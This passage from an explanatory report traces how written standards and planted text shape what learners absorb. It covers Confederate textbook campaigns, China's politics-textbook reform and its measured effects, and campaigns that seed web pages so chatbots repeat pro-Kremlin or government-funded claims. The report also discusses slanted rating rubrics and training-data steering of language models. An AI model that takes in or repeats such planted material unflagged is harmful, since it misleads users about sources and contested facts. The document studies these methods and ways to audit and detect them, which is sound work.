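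The rest of the pamphlet consists mostly of quotations under eleven headings, such as "Secession Was not Rebellion". The Library of Virginia points out that most of the people quoted were Northerners and none was Black. To argue that the war was not about slavery, Rutherford quoted Lincoln's promise in 1861 to leave slavery alone where it already existed. The promise was real, but it concerned Northern intentions and is little evidence of why the South seceded. She was also careless, crediting a passage in *The Federalist* to Daniel Webster, who was five years old when those essays began to appear.

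Rutherford's next book, *Truths of History*, named the textbooks she objected to, and the veterans' magazine printed monthly lists of condemned and recommended titles. According to an essay on the history site Bunk, she sent hundreds of women into classrooms and school offices with the pamphlet as their checklist.

In 1921 Rutherford claimed that 81 percent of the South's schools and colleges used textbooks "untrue to the South" and that another 17 percent used books with important omissions. Four years earlier, the Daughters' textbook committee had reported excellent progress in getting fair histories into public schools. Rutherford may have wanted to alarm her readers, or may have applied a stricter standard than the committee had. Either way, such figures are a poor measure of what Southern textbooks contained.

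### The fight over Muzzey's history

The best-documented fight was over *An American History* (1911) by David Muzzey, a well-known history professor. Ginn & Company, which later let utility managers edit Hill's civics textbook, published it. Muzzey named slavery as the cause of the war and called secession unconstitutional. According to Facing South, he broke every one of Rutherford's rules.

North Carolina's commission nevertheless approved the book in early 1920. When the Daughters protested, the state superintendent, E.C. Brooks, required changes to the wording. The Daughters then demanded a complete ban, in keeping with another of Rutherford's rules, that reviewers should never accept a book on a promise of revision. Their campaign lasted two years and included letters to officials, critiques from the joint committee and a series of newspaper stories. In 1922 the commission let Muzzey's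 contract lapse.

Brooks complained privately that the commissioners who had chosen the book were loyal to the Lost Cause, and that competing publishers were stirring up the protest. If he was right, the commissioners, using their own judgement, had been more lenient than the written test. The test also gave Muzzey's competitors a respectable way to attack his book.

### Texas and the publishers

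Texas shows how much could depend on a single buyer. In 1937 its state board chose 29 schoolbooks while some 75 publishers' agents waited in an Austin hotel lobby, according to Time's *Education* (1937). Texas was the country's largest textbook buyer, spending about $2 million a year, and it bought each adopted title exclusively for five years. The contract for seventh-grade American history alone was worth about $234,000. Harcourt, Brace lost that contract even though it had revised its book for the contest and offered the lower price, and its agent had driven 50,000 miles around the state to win support.

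Texas accounted for only about 4 percent of national textbook sales, which were about $50 million. About half the states bought books as Texas did, but three-quarters of the market by school population was in places where school boards let teachers choose from an approved list. Texas's influence came more from how it bought books than from its share of sales, because a publisher who offended the Texas board lost orders from the whole state for five years, rather than from a single town.

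Time's article does not mention the Confederate groups, so the 1937 contest is evidence that the leverage existed, but not that those groups used it. But the chairman of the joint committee had written in 1921 that his group was already selecting histories in partnership with Texas and Mississippi. Time also found that publishers everywhere had learned to avoid certain words, especially for Southern readers, and sold books on evolution that called it "development". The Texas textbook committee once turned down a biography of Thomas Edison because it feared that a Baptist preacher would attack the book.

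Publishers who wanted Southern sales could print a separate edition. Muzzey's publisher sold a softened version of his history in Alabama, and by the 1960s one firm's editors were calling their all-white Southern editions "mint juleps", after the Southern drink. Separate editions kept the changes within the region, whereas a single national book that offended nobody could spread Southern criteria to pupils in Boston or Chicago.

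Bohan and colleagues believe that Northern textbooks did move this way. They compared three Southern and three Northern textbooks published between 1872 and 1911, then examined Muzzey's *A History of Our Country* (1936), a national best-seller. One of their examples is Fort Pillow, where Confederate troops reportedly killed several hundred Black soldiers who were trying to surrender. A Northern textbook from 1875 called it a massacre, but one from 1899 left it out. All three Northern books failed Rutherford's test, but Muzzey's met four of the six demands that Bohan and colleagues checked, mostly by omission. It did not say that the South fought to protect slavery or that slaveholders were cruel.

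The change in Muzzey's work is striking because his 1911 book had reportedly broken every rule, but that does not prove that he or Ginn gave way to Southern buyers. Six textbooks and one sequel are a small sample, and the omission of Fort Pillow came twenty years before the Measuring Rod. Many Northern historians of the period also held racist views, which Bohan and colleagues acknowledge as another possible reason for the omission.

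### How long the account lasted

Southern schools kept teaching the Lost Cause after the campaign faded. The heritage groups were losing influence by the 1930s, but in the 1950s Virginia commissioned new textbooks that described slavery as a generally happy condition, and schools used them into the 1970s. The Library of Virginia treats the Measuring Rod as a foundation for these books. But by then segregationist politicians had their own reason to want such books, because federal courts were ordering schools to integrate. Rutherford's criteria may have shaped what they asked for, but it's hard to say how much.

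In Mississippi the account lasted until a court intervened. In 1974 the state's reviewers voted five to two, along racial lines, against *Mississippi: Conflict and Change*, a prize-winning history by James Loewen and Charles Sallis that covered lynching and the civil rights movement. Loewen and Sallis sued, and in 1980 won a court order requiring the state to adopt the book.

Traces may have survived even longer. In *Time to De-Confederatize the Textbook*, Loewen examined six American history textbooks written after 2000 and found neo-Confederate influence in one middle-school book's explanation of secession. McPherson, one of that book's three named authors, had written about the Southern textbook campaign. Loewen was hardly a neutral judge, since he had spent years fighting such books, but if he was right, a leading expert on how the old account spread had missed it in a textbook that carried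 his name.

### Whether it changed beliefs

The evidence on beliefs is thin. In a 2011 Pew Research Center poll, 48 percent of Americans said the war was mainly about states' rights and 38 percent said slavery. In a 2015 Marist poll, 53 percent said slavery was the main reason for the war. Among Southerners, 49 percent said it was not, compared with about 40 percent in the Northeast and Midwest.

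The textbooks' influence could explain these figures, but so could other things. The regional gap is modest. In the Pew poll, people under 30 were the most likely to answer "states' rights", at 60 percent, although they started school long after Virginia and Mississippi gave up the old books. They may have read a milder version of the claim in national textbooks, or picked it up from relatives, films or politics.

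Mary Lewis Morris, a Nashville schoolgirl, burned her Northern history book because "it made the Yankees win all the battles". King cites her story as proof that the Lost Cause had persuaded children, but her textbook taught the opposite. She had presumably learned her view of the war at home, and many of the pupils who later used approved textbooks must have come to school with similar views.

Economists have measured how related ideas spread by other routes. *The Confederate Diaspora* finds that Southerners who moved away after the war passed their norms on to their children and to non-Southern neighbours, with effects on racial inequality that persist today. *Reconciliation Narratives* finds that *The Birth of a Nation*, a 1915 film that glorified the Ku Klux Klan, encouraged reconciliation between white Northerners and Southerners, partly by increasing discrimination against Black Americans.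 Neither study measures the effect of schoolbooks, but because related ideas also spread through migration and film, a poll taken a century later cannot isolate that effect.

### Why openness did not stop it

Anyone could have found out about this campaign. In June 1922 the Chicago Tribune accused the veterans of imposing their own version of the war on children "regardless of accuracy", and the New York Times attacked their claims about Lincoln. Much of *Public opinion and the teaching of history in the United States* (Pierce, 1926) covers the pressure groups that were trying to control textbooks.

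But exposure only works if it reaches people who object and can act. The power companies suffered when their methods were exposed because many of the people they had influenced had not known about them. In the South, the officials who chose the books knew who was lobbying them, and many agreed with the lobbyists. Readers of the Chicago Tribune had no vote on North Carolina's commission. Black Southerners had good reason to object, but their states had largely shut them out of politics, and their schools often received the white schools' old books.

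Dissenters could also lose their jobs. In 1911 Enoch Banks, who chaired the history department at the University of Florida, published an article arguing that slavery had caused secession. The Daughters and their allies demanded his dismissal, and he had to resign within weeks.

The campaigners also presented their criteria as a defence against bias. Rutherford promised "absolute fairness" to both sides, and a 1904 Mississippi law allowed only "fair and impartial" histories of the war. An official could apply these criteria and sincerely believe he was removing bias. When Mississippi's choice of textbooks finally came to court, Loewen and Sallis argued that the reviewers had violated the state's own objective standards for selecting books. Unlike a newspaper, the judge could overrule the reviewers.

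### The comparison with scoring rubrics

The Measuring Rod roughly resembles the written guidelines and rubrics that data workers use to decide which chatbot answers to prefer. In both cases, whoever writes the standards influences text that other people write.

Suppose a rubric gives extra credit to answers that explain a government's reasons for a policy before mentioning any criticism. Even if hundreds of raters applied it honestly and every high-scoring answer was accurate and polite, training would still push the model towards the government's point of view. An auditor would need to examine the rubric as well as the raters' work, which would show only that the raters had followed their instructions.

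One simple check on a rubric is to swap the names of the two sides and see whether its rules change. Rutherford's rules protected slaveholders from criticism but not abolitionists, and they required Southern heroes wherever Northern ones appeared but not the reverse. Swapping the names would make similar gaps in a rubric easy to spot. It would not reveal the problem with a rule such as equal space for Lincoln and Davis, which stays the same after the swap but assumes that the two deserve equal treatment.

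The two cases differ in several ways. Muzzey's publisher could sell a softened book in Alabama and a franker one elsewhere, whereas a developer that trains one general model on a slanted rubric may pass the slant to all its users. The developer can, however, rewrite a supplier's rubric or use its own. The Measuring Rod had public critics, but rubrics are usually private.

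## China's 2004–2010 textbook reform and its measured effect on students

Nobody measured whether the power companies' booklets or the Southern histories changed what pupils believed. Economists could measure this in China, where provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. Students who entered high school a year apart in the same province could therefore study different books. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compared such students to estimate how the new books affected their political attitudes. Several attitudes moved in the direction the government wanted, by amounts too small to notice in any one student.

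### What the government wanted and what it changed

The government was open about its aims. In 2001 the Ministry of Education said schooling should give students "a correct worldview", along with the right values and outlook on life. In 2004 the State Council, the government's highest administrative body, issued a memo on the ideological and moral education of young people that guided the writing of the politics textbooks. Tian Xinming, who chaired the committee that rewrote them, called the work "an act at the state level". Because students knew who was behind their textbooks, the case is evidence only about whether such material changes students' views, not about the effect of hiding its source.

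Cantoni and colleagues compared the old and new textbooks and found a new section on government, which taught that the state's authority rests on the rule of law. The new books explained how citizens vote for village heads and local congresses, but they distinguished "orderly" participation, under the leadership of the Communist Party, from disorderly participation. They also called state-owned companies the backbone of the economy and warned that markets left alone cause waste, instability and wide gaps in income.

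The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones. "Democracy" rose from 11 appearances to 282, while "market economy" fell from 208 to 67. The new books were about a fifth longer, and their count included a volume on culture that had no equivalent in the old set, which may explain part of the rise in "Chinese ethnic group" from 1 to 100. The government had also named the environment as a concern, but "environmental protection" appeared only four times. The syllabus for the *gaokao*, the national college entrance exam, changed along with the books, so teachers and students had good reason to study the new passages.

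### Comparing students a year apart

In April and May 2013, Cantoni and colleagues emailed all undergraduates at Peking University, one of China's most selective universities, and 1,954 completed an online survey. These students had entered high school between 2006 and 2009 in 29 provinces. Thirteen provinces had switched textbooks during those years, so the survey included students who entered before and after the switch. When shown pictures of textbook covers, about 94 percent picked the book that their province and year of entry predicted.

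Simply comparing the 1,335 students who had used the new books with the 619 who had used the old ones would be misleading. The first group was younger, and richer provinces had generally switched earlier. Cantoni and colleagues dealt with both problems by using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that Province A brought in the new books for students entering in 2008 while Province B kept the old ones, and that these shares of students trusted their local government:

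| | Entered in 2007 | Entered in 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province A (new books from 2008) | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Province B (old books in both years) | 34% | 38% | +4 points |

Trust rose by 12 points in Province A, but it rose by 4 points in Province B without any new books. The estimated effect of the books is the difference between the two changes:

(42 − 30) − (38 − 34) = 8 points

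Lasting differences between the provinces drop out because the calculation compares each province with itself. So does anything that affected the 2008 entrants everywhere, because it shows up in Province B as well. The study did the same for all the provinces together with the equation

*y* = *γ* + *δ* + *βN* + *ε*

where *y* is a student's answer, *γ* is an allowance for the year of entry, *δ* is an allowance for the province, and *ε* is whatever else makes students differ. *N* is 1 for students who had the new books and 0 for the rest, so *β* is the estimated effect of the books.

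All this assumes that trust would have risen equally in both provinces without the new books. Provinces did not switch at random, since each had to train its teachers first. But any other explanation would need something that affected the students entering in one year and largely missed those a year ahead. The 2008 Sichuan earthquake, for example, would have affected both groups. Cantoni and colleagues found little sign that attitudes were already changing before the switch, and accounting for school spending or changes of provincial leader barely changed the results. When they shuffled the switching dates among the provinces 10,000 times, only about 2 percent of the shuffles produced as strong a result for trust in government as the real dates did.

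### What moved and what did not

Most of the results below combine several questions into one index, measured in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' answers varied. An effect of 0.25 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to above roughly 60 percent of it. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the books had no effect. The stricter p-value takes into account that students from the same province may resemble each other even if they entered in different years.

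| Outcome | Estimated effect | p-value | Stricter p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government bodies | +0.25 SD | 0.006 | 0.062 |
| Belief that officials are public-spirited and bribes unnecessary | +0.16 SD | 0.015 | 0.048 |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 SD | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Doubts about unrestrained democracy | +0.16 SD | 0.067 | 0.190 |
| Doubts about free markets (one question) | +8.7 points | 0.034 | 0.074 |
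| Sense of shared identity with ethnic minorities | +0.06 SD | 0.401 | 0.550 |
| Support for protecting the environment | −0.16 SD | 0.104 | 0.166 |
| Political activity | +0.08 SD | 0.376 | 0.480 |
| Avoiding stocks and bonds | +0.21 SD | 0.006 | 0.054 |
| Having worked with minority students (one question) | +0.2 points | 0.957 | 0.926 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, five of these results pass the first test but only two pass the stricter second one, so Cantoni and colleagues are a little generous when they write that the stricter test does not affect their conclusions. One of those two is the belief that China is democratic, but its estimate falls to 0.12 SD and is no longer clearly different from zero if each province is allowed its own trend over time. The estimate for trust in government is more robust to that change, at 0.22 SD.

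The new books had almost exactly zero effect on how much students said they trusted banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations and people in general, none of which the books should have changed. This is the most convincing evidence that the content mattered, because it suggests the books did not simply make students more trusting overall. The two results on democracy also fit what the books taught. Students who used them saw China as more democratic but had more doubts about whether ordinary people could judge who would make a good village head.

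Some of the change may have come from true information. Students with the new books were about 8 percentage points more likely to know that villagers elect their village heads, and Cantoni and colleagues think such facts may have affected attitudes too. The books failed to make students more pro-environment, perhaps because they said so little about the environment or because students saw protecting it as a threat to economic growth.

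The evidence on behaviour is mixed and self-reported. Students who used the new textbooks were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have bought stocks, which fits their greater doubts about markets, though about nine in ten of all students surveyed had never bought any. Political activity did not clearly change. Students had few chances to be politically active, and the youngest had arrived in Beijing after its most recent local election. Cantoni and colleagues therefore used the Asian Barometer, a survey of a broader and older population, in which people who trusted local officials more were less likely to protest or refuse to pay taxes. From this they calculate that the new textbooks might make students 15 to 20 percent less likely to do either. This estimate is speculative, because a bad experience with officials could both reduce people's trust and lead them to protest.

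### How many students the books persuaded

Economists often calculate a persuasion rate because an average shift does not show how many people changed their minds. The rate is the percentage of people who came to hold a view because of the message, among those who would not have held it otherwise. In the invented example, 34 percent of Province A's 2008 entrants would have trusted the government anyway (30 plus the 4-point rise in Province B). Of the remaining 66 percent, 8 percentage points came to trust it because of the new books, a persuasion rate of about 12 percent.

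Cantoni and colleagues report a median persuasion rate of 8 percent across their questions, and rates above 20 percent for more than a quarter of them. Earlier research had put the rate for the American television channel Fox News at about 3 to 8 percent. The highest rates need careful interpretation. The rate for trust in local government was 47 percent, but they counted any answer at or above the median, which was 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, as the view the government wanted. A student who moved from distrust to the middle of the scale counted as persuaded. Only 23 percent of students with the old textbooks had answered below 3.

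*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) identifies two further problems with the persuasion rates. First, Cantoni and colleagues divided each effect by an average taken over all students, when they should have divided it by the share of new-book students who would have lacked the view without the new books. Second, when provinces switch at different times, a single pooled estimate can weight the provinces' effects so that the result is not the average effect for any real group. This second problem also applies to the effects in the table. Jun and Lee instead estimate the effect for each group of provinces that switched together, then combine the estimates.

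Jun and Lee also point out that some students may have reacted against the books. The 8-point gain in the example could be the net result of the books winning over 10 students in every hundred and putting off 2. In that case the usual calculation understates how many students the books persuaded.

### Whether students meant what they wrote

The survey recorded what students said, which may differ from what they believed. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2014), an early version of the study, acknowledged this in its summary by referring to "stated beliefs and attitudes", but the published article's summary omits the word "stated".

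Students may have given the answers they had memorised for the *gaokao*. Cantoni and colleagues reply that most of their questions came from existing social surveys and that students had never been examined on how far they trusted officials. Responses also did not cluster on one officially approved answer. The most common rating for local government was 3 with both the old and new textbooks, while the share answering 4 rose from 24 to 36 percent with the new ones. Students on the science track, for whom the politics exam mattered much less, showed similar shifts in trust, but their doubts about markets rose by only 3.6 points, against 21 points among humanities students. The humanities students may have learned the material better, or they may have become more used to giving the expected answer.

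Fear of criticising the government might also have affected students' answers, but there is fairly good evidence against this. The survey was confidential and avoided taboo subjects such as multi-party elections, 65 percent of students rated local government at 3 or below, and students who described themselves as cautious about risk responded to the books no differently from the others. This evidence is weaker against the possibility that the books changed what students thought a reasonable person says without changing their private convictions. Cantoni and colleagues accept that this could happen, and note that it might have political consequences of its own.

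### An elite sample, a few years later

Peking University students are very good at learning textbook material, so the effect on them could be larger than on other students. But they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which could make them harder to persuade. Cantoni and colleagues lean towards the second view and suggest their estimates may understate the effect on Chinese students as a whole, but they have no data on students elsewhere to test this.

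Fewer than a fifth of the university's undergraduates answered the online survey. In 2014 a team of students took a paper version to the dormitories and asked 446 people who had not taken part to fill it in, and 347 did. The estimated effects were in the same direction as in the online survey for 8 of 12 outcomes. However, the small sample made the estimates very imprecise, and the effect on doubts about unrestrained democracy was in the opposite direction, so the second survey offers only limited reassurance about the low online response rate.

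The new curriculum might also have changed who got into Peking University, if students who agreed with the books did better in the exam. The science-track results count against this, because politics mattered little for those students' admission. Students with old and new books also had similar family backgrounds, after controlling for province and year of entry.

The students took the survey about three and a half to six and a half years after starting high school, where they had studied these books in their first year. Among those who had the new books, the shifts were about as large in the older groups as in the youngest, so they did not fade quickly. But everyone in the sample was still at university, so the survey cannot show whether their views changed once they had jobs and had to deal with local officials themselves.

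### What carries over to AI models

The sizes of these effects can't be used to predict how training data would affect AI models, because a quarter of a standard deviation among undergraduates can't be converted into a number of training examples. Students also heard other views from parents, friends and the internet, and they could discount what they read in the books because they knew who had written them. The difference between stated and held beliefs matters less for a chatbot, because it affects its users through its answers.

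The economists' method of comparing otherwise similar learners who had different material does carry over to AI models. A developer can make a cleaner comparison by training the same model with and without one supplier's data, without having to assume that two provinces would have changed in the same way. If the model becomes more favourable to one government, testing its views of other governments would serve the same purpose as the questions about banks and foreign investors, by showing whether the model has become loyal to that government or just more agreeable.

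Cantoni and colleagues knew which attitudes to ask about because the Chinese government had published its aims. A developer would lack this advantage, because a supplier trying to steer a model in secret would not publish its aims.

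## Web text written to change what chatbots say

Most known attempts to influence chatbots outside the laboratory use ordinary web pages. A pro-Russian network publishes millions of articles a year, and American firms working for the Israeli government run websites meant at least partly for AI models. Some of the people trying to influence chatbots have put their aims in writing. Whether such pages change a model's dispositions or only some of its answers depends on how the text reaches the model.

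### Training and retrieval

A web page can reach a model through training or retrieval. If the developer includes the page in the training data, it slightly changes the model's weights. In retrieval, the software around the model runs a web search while the chatbot is answering a question and copies passages from the results into the model's input. The model uses these passages to write its answer, and its weights stay the same.

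A new page can affect retrieved answers within days, but mainly for questions that bring it up in a search. The answer often links to the page, and the effect ends if the search tool blocks the site. A page used as training data has no effect until the developer's next training run, but the effect then stays in the model and can appear in answers on other subjects, with no link to its source. Only training changes a model's dispositions, so a page that works purely through retrieval is not value steering in the strict sense, though it may mislead just as many people.

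Press reports often confuse text that chatbots are trained on with text they find through web search. Meduza (2025) reported that a Russian network had flooded training data, but the audit it was covering had tested chatbots' answers, which by themselves are not enough to tell whether the text came through training or search. Responsible Statecraft explained an Israeli contract by pointing out that chatbots are trained on text from all over the internet. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, was more careful about a later campaign, explaining that influencing what a chatbot looks up is different from retraining it. An auditor can distinguish the two by asking the same question with web search switched off.

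### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models rather than human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The project inferred this from how the network behaved, and nobody has published an instruction or contract that confirms it.

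The next month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. They included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Copilot, according to the AI Incident Database, which reproduces part of the audit. The chatbots repeated the false stories in 33 percent of their answers. NewsGuard asked only about stories the network was already promoting, so this figure does not measure how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in general.

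Academic researchers who audited four chatbots later in 2025 found much lower rates. About 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. The researchers blamed "data voids", subjects with little reliable coverage, and argued that publishing more trustworthy material would help more than raising alarm about manipulation. They described their audit as preliminary and narrow.

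A third audit, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), counted how often chatbots cited Russian state media. It was done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. According to the Odessa Journal, about 18 percent of answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources. The wording of the question made a large difference, with the rate rising from just over 10 percent for neutral questions to about 25 percent for questions that invited a pro-Russian answer.

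The newest figures look much worse, mainly because of how the auditors chose their questions. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had announced its capture in July 2026, but Russia had not taken it, so mainstream outlets had no capture to report. Mistral answered once that Russia had taken the village, but its answer changed when the auditors repeated the question, and in one case it found no evidence for the claim. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation.

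| Audit | What it asked about | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False stories from Pravda sites | Answers repeating the story | 33% |
| Academic audit, October 2025 | Russian disinformation | Answers repeating it | 5% |
| Same audit | Same | Answers referring to Pravda sites | 8% |
| ISD, October 2025 | Subjects of Russian propaganda | Answers citing Russian state or pro-Kremlin sources | 18% |
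| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Answers repeating the claim, with or without a warning | Claude 70%, Mistral 71% |
| Same audit | Same | Answers presenting the claim as true | Claude about 20%, Mistral about 34% |

The last row comes from multiplying two of GDI's figures. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 percent of the answers that repeated it, and Claude did so in 28 percent. These rates can't be used to tell whether the problem grew between 2025 and 2026, because the audits used different questions, models and definitions. GDI also counted Kremlin-aligned sites in general, so its results don't measure the Pravda network's own influence.

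Data voids and deliberate manipulation are compatible explanations. Reliable outlets rarely report that an invented event did not happen, so anyone who invents one also creates the void. The Volnoye claim was weeks old and both models were searching the web, so retrieval explains those answers much better than training does. GDI also blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block and for one with it. The answers agreed with the false claims about as often either way, perhaps because other sites carried the same claims, but 34 answers are too few to tell.

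These audits also have trouble measuring the chatbots the public uses. When the British think tank Demos reported in July 2026 that chatbots were citing propaganda from a sanctioned Russian outlet, OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers. Mistral objected that Demos had tested its raw models rather than its finished assistant. Counting links can also miss sources. Claude sometimes searched without producing citations, so GDI had to read the answers to identify their sources.

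A test published by the Institute of the Estonian Language in 2026 covers far more models, scoring 60 of them on 75 questions about 14 propaganda narratives in three languages, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* Claude models scored highest, while Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model did the scoring, which might have favoured other Claude models, although disinformation experts checked its judgements. The ranking still matches GDI's finding that Claude challenged false claims more often than Mistral did.

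The Pravda network's claims may be more likely to enter training data through other people's pages than through its own sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites cited on Wikipedia and in Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X. Developers commonly train on Wikipedia and treat it as a good source, so a developer who excluded every Pravda site would still pick up claims that had reached Wikipedia this way.

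### Contracts to influence chatbots

The purpose of the Israeli campaigns is better documented because the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign client to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts, which anyone can read.

Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025. Havas, an advertising group, had hired the firm on behalf of the State of Israel. According to Sludge (2025), an American news site that covers lobbying, the contract was worth $6 million and ran to the end of 2025. It required "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". It also required at least 50 million views a month, mostly through material for young people on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, so influencing chatbots was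 one task in a broader advertising campaign.

Later reports put the total much higher. Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), which reproduces an investigation by Drop Site News, describes a $46.5 million contract to influence chatbots. The filings provide better evidence for the amount than for its stated purpose. An update filed by Clock Tower X (2026) in June lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million for "Digital Advertising" from April to October, a total of $31.5 million. It describes a national campaign against antisemitism and does not mention chatbots. Adding the original $6 million and $9 million reported from another agreement brings the total to $46.5 million, which is presumably how Drop Site reached its figure. The update also refers to activities "consistent with the registration", so the chatbot work may have continued, but outsiders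 can't tell how much of the money paid for it.

The second firm, Piro, filed its agreement on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026). The agreement covers a $900,000 pilot of online videos for Israel's government advertising agency, again through Havas. The Jerusalem Post found a further $100,000 order from July for "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" about Israel and other subjects.

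| Agreement | Client | Sum | Task as disclosed | Mentions chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X, to December 2025 | Havas, for Israel | $6 million | Social media, advertising, websites | Yes |
| Clock Tower X, April to October 2026 | Havas, for Israel | $31.5 million | Digital advertising | No |
| Piro, April 2026 | Havas, for Israel's advertising agency | $900,000 | Video and social-media pilot | No |
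| Piro, July 2026 | Havas, for the same agency and the foreign ministry | $100,000 | Research, articles and distribution | Not in the published extracts |

Clock Tower X built at least 11 websites, including a law blog and two fact-checking sites. Most have only a few hundred visitors a month. Each looks like the site of an independent organisation but carries a notice that the firm runs it on behalf of Israel. Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was trying to influence chatbots and defended the work as correcting false claims (Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*). Visitors to a site can find the notice, but a chatbot may repeat the site's claims without it, so the chatbot's users may not learn who is behind them.

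Piro distributes reports by the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published 124 of them in nine days, according to *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026). Many have titles that resemble questions to a chatbot, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?" The institute says on its website that it is government-funded, and it does not call itself independent. The Jerusalem Post notes that the filings don't show how much of Piro's $1 million went to the institute. In September 2026, *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* (Thakker, 2026) reported on another site that seemed designed for AI models.

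The evidence that these sites work is mixed. Parscale's team said it was "seeing success" with chatbots but declined to provide data. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any Clock Tower X site. Politico found that ChatGPT cited the Hanover Institute when asked neutral questions, and The Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, relied on it heavily when asked whether Israel's army was the world's most moral. Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok gave no sources. According to Wullman's Hebrew report, *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* (2026), even officials admit that the results so far are unimpressive.

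All these tests concern retrieval. The best evidence for a training route comes from Dnevni avaz's *Umjetna inteligencija pod pritiskom* (2026), which reports that pages from the Clock Tower X network have entered Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers use for pretraining. Disinformation experts who reviewed Drop Site's analysis of chatbot answers and training data concluded that the campaign was working. But each developer's filters may remove these pages, and any that remain would be at most a few hundred articles among everything else written about Gaza. To show that the articles had changed a model, researchers would need to find a shift in its answers that persisted with search switched off and that other coverage could not explain.

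The American record is also limited to clients who hire firms in the United States and obey the law, so Israel's prominence in it does not show that Israel does more of this than other governments.

### State media in training data

The best evidence that web text changes models themselves comes from material written mainly for people. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of how government control of the press affects models through their training data. In the first, they found that models' answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This correlation does not show that media control is the cause, since people in those countries may write differently about their governments for other reasons, including fear.

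Waight and colleagues therefore looked more closely at China, where the state scripts some news articles and selects others for wide distribution. They found large amounts of this material in open Chinese-language training data. Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the team tested whether their models had memorized phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media, giving each model the first half of a phrase and checking whether it could supply the rest. The models completed these phrases more often than phrases from ordinary web pages, which suggests that the state-coordinated phrases appeared many times in their training data.

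The original tests date from 2023 and 2024. When Messing, one of the co-authors, repeated the memory test on newer models, they completed the phrases substantially more often. The increase may partly reflect newer models' better memory for text in general, but it shows that the finding wasn't limited to outdated models. However, completing a slogan doesn't show that a model's opinions have changed.

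To test this directly, Waight and colleagues took a model with publicly available weights and continued its pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media. Afterwards, it gave more positive answers about China's political institutions and leaders. The added training must have caused the change, since it was the only difference between the two versions. However, the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in an ordinary model, because it concentrated state media at the end of training, whereas an ordinary model sees the same articles scattered through trillions of words.

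Two further audits tested commercial models for the same bias. Waight and colleagues asked identical questions in Chinese and English, and the models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese. The training experiment makes state media a plausible cause, but the audits cannot separate its effect from the effects of other differences between Chinese and English text, or of developers' fine-tuning choices for different languages.

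Language matters partly because some languages have so little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a collection of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages and measures how common such pages are in large web archives. In Uyghur, spoken mainly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, state media made up 17.8 percent of all the web text. English has far more independent writing to dilute it. Even there the mix has changed: among state-media pages in English, the share from outlets whose governments control the editorial line rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. (This is a share of state-media pages, not of the whole English web.)

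These findings show that text can shift a model's political answers without containing instructions or secret triggers, and that testers who ask only in English may miss the shift. They don't establish covert value steering, because a government that controls its press for domestic reasons is not necessarily trying to steer AI models. Waight and colleagues warn, however, that governments now have an extra reason to control their media. A state that wanted to influence models this way would not need access to any developer, although it would have little control over which models used its text.

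### Paid suppliers and fine-tuning services

No case made public by early December 2026 shows anyone deliberately steering a model's values through a paid data supplier or a fine-tuning service. The Pravda network and the Israeli contractors published on the open web. As far as anyone has reported, the Mercor breach involved only theft. The text planted in DeepSeek's training data weakened the model's safety guardrails rather than giving it a new loyalty.

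How much this absence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a real case would have been to come out. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a supplier has already steered a widely used model. If such a case had only a 10 percent chance of becoming public by now, hearing of none should barely change that estimate:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

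If exposure had been 90 percent likely, the same silence would bring the estimate down to about 2 percent.

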